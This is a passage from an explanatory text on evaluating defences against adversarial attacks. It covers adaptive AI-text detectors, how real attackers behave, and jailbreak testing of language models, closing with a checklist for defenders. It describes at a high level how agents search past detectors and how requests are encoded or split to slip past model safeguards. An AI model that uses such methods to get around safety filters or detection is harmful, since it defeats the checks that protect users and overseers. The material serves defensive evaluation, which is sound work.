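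The main version starts with known human-written texts and a batch of unlabelled new texts. It trains a classifier to label as few of the new texts as possible as human, while still labelling the known texts as human. New human texts resemble the known ones, so the classifier labels them as human too. The remaining new texts are probably AI-written, however they have been disguised.

The comparison with Pangram is uneven. The adaptive method had been adapted using unlabelled examples of the same disguise before the test, and Pangram had not. In the main experiments on disguised text, three-quarters of the sentences in the unlabelled batch were AI-written, although Ren and colleagues report that much smaller amounts also worked. The method classified single sentences, while Pangram classified whole summaries because it isn't designed for very short texts.

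The false positive rates also seem to differ. Pangram's detection rate was 27.0% and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on AI text and on human text, was 63.5%, so it must have labelled essentially all the human summaries correctly. After three rounds of new disguises, the adaptive method caught 99% of AI sentences with a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, so it must have mislabelled about 10% of the human sentences. A teacher could not act on a single flagged sentence, though combining the results for all the sentences in a document might reduce the error.

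The comparison with Ren and colleagues' own conventional detector is better evidence for adaptation, because that detector used the same kind of network and also classified sentences. In the third round, it caught 49.2% of the AI sentences and had a balanced accuracy of 69.3%. That implies a false positive rate of about 11%, close to the adaptive method's. At similar false positive rates, adaptation roughly doubled the share of disguised text that the detector caught.

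The detector can adapt to a new disguise only if the batch includes texts that use it. When the team kept the batch fixed, the attacking agent eventually found a way past this detector too. A company that checks thousands of texts a day could keep updating its batch, but a teacher with one suspicious essay could not. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might poison the adaptation by submitting misleading texts.

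The method also copes less well with changes in human writing over time. If the known human texts are old, the classifier may mistake a modern style for AI writing. The team addressed this by starting from known AI texts instead. That version recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020, but it was worse at catching AI text.

No detector can succeed if human and AI writing become too similar. Ren and colleagues express this limit using total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of texts have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + distance)/2. At a distance of 0.4, no detector could exceed 70%, however much data it had. In their experiments, the two kinds of writing were still almost completely separable, so the detectors failed because they were out of date, not because of this limit.

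### From the laboratory to real attackers

Laboratory attackers often have full knowledge of a model and follow its gradient. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that attackers outside the laboratory mostly use simpler tactics. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector that relies partly on a page's appearance. The pages' creators had, for example, blurred or cropped a company's logo, which takes no knowledge of the model.

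Other evidence supports this. Most teams in Microsoft's malware competition relied on their knowledge of Windows programs, and the malware authors that Talos tracked copied the same comment from one script to another.

A score from a gradient attack can therefore mislead a defender. It may overstate the danger from people who will never have access to the model's weights. It may also understate the danger from changes such as blurring a logo, which alters an image far more than a typical ε allows, so a detector with excellent certified robustness to small pixel changes could still miss the blurred logo.

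But the evidence on real attackers is incomplete. Defenders learn mostly about attacks they notice, so a careful attack may never appear in a case study. Attackers also have little reason to use advanced methods while simple ones work, and might turn to them if defenders blocked the simple ones.

Attackers can also optimise an attack without gradients. The agent that defeated Pangram used only the detector's verdicts, and Franco's attacking models saw only the targets' replies. About half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step. Such attacks used to require an expert's time, but somebody with a suitable language model can now automate much of the work, so what attackers did in 2022 is a weak guide to what they will do today.

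The system around the model can also differ between the laboratory and a finished product. Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a company might add, so attacks could succeed less often in a finished product. If the product has access to tools or private data, each successful attack could do more harm.

### What does carry over?

A successful attack on one system is usually more informative about another system than a failed attack. If adding unused content to files fools one scanner, anyone whose scanner also reads that content has good reason to test for the same weakness. If the attack fails, the reason may be a detail of the first scanner that other scanners don't share.

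A monotone detector keeps its guarantee against added content after retraining, as long as the new model is also monotone and uses features that additions can't lower. Its detection rate can still change, so the defender has to measure it again. With randomised smoothing, the defender has to recalculate the certified radius for each new model and input.

General patterns also carry over better than exact numbers. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into parts, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while the search attack succeeded in 8.52% and 5.02%. Adaptive attacks have also done better than fixed ones against image classifiers, prompt-injection defences and AI-text detectors. A defender can reasonably expect them to do better elsewhere too, but can't predict by how much without a test.

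Before relying on a published result, a defender can ask the following questions. If any answer is "no" or "unknown", the defender has a reason to repeat the test on their own system.

- **Model:** Is it the same version, with the same threshold and surrounding filters?
- **Data:** Do the test inputs match the system's own in subject, length, date and share of harmful cases?
- **Permitted changes:** Did the test include the changes that real attackers can make, including crude ones?
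- **Attacker:** Could the attacker adapt to this defence, with at least as many tries as a real attacker would have?
- **Metric:** Is it clear what the figure counts, and is the false positive rate low enough for daily use?
- **Tester:** Has anyone without a stake in the result confirmed it?
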